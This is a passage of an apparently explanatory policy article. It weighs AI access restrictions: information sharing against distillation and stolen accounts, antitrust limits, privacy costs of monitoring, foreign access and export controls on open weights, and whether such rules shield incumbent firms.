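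There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014, US competition authorities said their rules shouldn't stand in the way of legitimate information sharing, and Congress put a similar protection into law the following year. An article in Just Security, written by a member of an organisation that has asked the authorities for the same assurance about distillation, proposes that Congress follow that assurance with a statute.

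The protection should distinguish between sharing facts and agreeing on what to do about them. If one company tells another that 500 accounts share a stolen card, each can check the accounts and decide for itself. If companies agree in advance to ban any customer that one of them bans, a start-up flagged by mistake could lose every supplier at once. Such an agreement would also look much more like a boycott. A law could allow companies to exchange account details and attack methods while forbidding any discussion of prices or of which lawful customers to refuse.

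### Privacy and foreign users

Checking customers and their requests means collecting information about millions of innocent people. Ansari notes that monitoring each request raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring a few training runs. For example, people who ask a chatbot about a divorce or an illness may reveal more than their bank records would.

A government could reduce the loss of privacy by having providers store customers' identity documents separately from their conversations and link the two only when several signals point to misuse. Short retention periods and penalties for using the data for anything else would also help. Some privacy would still be lost, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for access to the most dangerous abilities.

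Controls on foreign access work on American companies, which can refuse a customer in Germany as easily as one in China, but they work poorly on a Chinese company that uses a reseller in a third country. Just Security therefore recommends that the US enlist allies against the account networks, though allies may be less willing to help if they can't rely on American models themselves. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the order against Anthropic undercut the government's own programme to sell American AI abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, observes that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open political debate.

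The US could answer much of this by limiting controls to particular countries and uses, as its export rules usually do, and by guaranteeing approved allies continued access. These steps wouldn't help with published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after publication, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. A law against publishing weights might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including speech protections in any licensing system either way.

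### Do restrictions protect established companies?

The companies that warn most strongly about copying also profit from having fewer competitors. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its answers to train a model meant to replace its own. If governments enforce terms like this, they may protect a company's market as well as national security.

Fixed costs also favour large companies. If identity checks and reports cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and half from one that earns $10 million. If the government helps choose who gets early access, well-connected firms will probably do best. Axios' sources expected the federal framework to leave out many companies with less advanced models, which would spare them the review but give them no say in the framework.

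Supporters of restrictions have good answers to some of these criticisms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. H.R. 8283 targets companies from countries of concern, so an American start-up that broke OpenAI's terms would face a lawsuit at worst. The bill doesn't stop anyone from distilling an open-weight model whose licence allows it.

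These answers don't address restrictions that outlast their purpose. If an open-weight model can already do what a restricted one does, keeping the restriction mainly protects the seller from competition. A regulator could prevent this by having every restriction expire, perhaps after six months, unless the company or agency that wants to extend it shows that the restricted model still offers attackers capabilities they can't get from an open-weight one.
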